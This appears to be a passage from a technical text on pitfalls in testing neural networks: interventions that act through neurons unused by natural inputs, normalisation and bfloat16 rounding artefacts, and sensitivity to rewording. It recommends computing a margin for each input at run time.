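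An intervention can produce its result through a part of the network that text never uses. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example with two classes, A and B. One neuron computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

and outputs 0 for every natural vector of either class. A common method adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a vector from class B. This turns (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the neuron now outputs 0.5. The network switches its answer to A, as the experimenter hoped, but only because of a neuron that plays no part in natural examples of A. One safeguard is to list the neurons that are active after the intervention and check whether they are ever active on recorded text.

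Normalisation complicates experiments that copy individual coordinates from one vector to another. Grant and colleagues show that combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 41% longer than either. If the experimenter copies coordinates after normalisation, the layer may receive a vector that normalisation can't produce. If the experimenter copies them before, normalisation rescales the result and changes coordinates that were meant to stay the same.

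Rounding can create or conceal violations. The bfloat16 format keeps eight significant binary digits, so numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Scores of 24.00 and 24.05 become equal, and any attention weight above about 0.998 rounds to 1. Weights recorded in this format are therefore too coarse to test a tolerance of 0.1%. It is safer to record the queries and keys as the deployed network computes them and calculate the margins in 32-bit arithmetic. The output error should still be measured in the deployed format, since the claim is about the deployed network.

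The text the network receives may also change after the test. Hu and colleagues measured a failure rate of 8.06% for Qwen3-32B on one collection of reworded questions and 2.48% on another. Small changes in format matter too. In a later experiment, they presented the same rewordings with the answer options in four orders. Of the 32 rewordings that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one order, and none did so in all four.

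A new text source therefore needs a new sample. For properties with a margin condition, calculating the margin for each input while the network is in use gives more direct protection. If the margin is large enough for the input's length, the error bound applies, whatever the source of the text. Otherwise, the system can flag the input as outside the proof's coverage.
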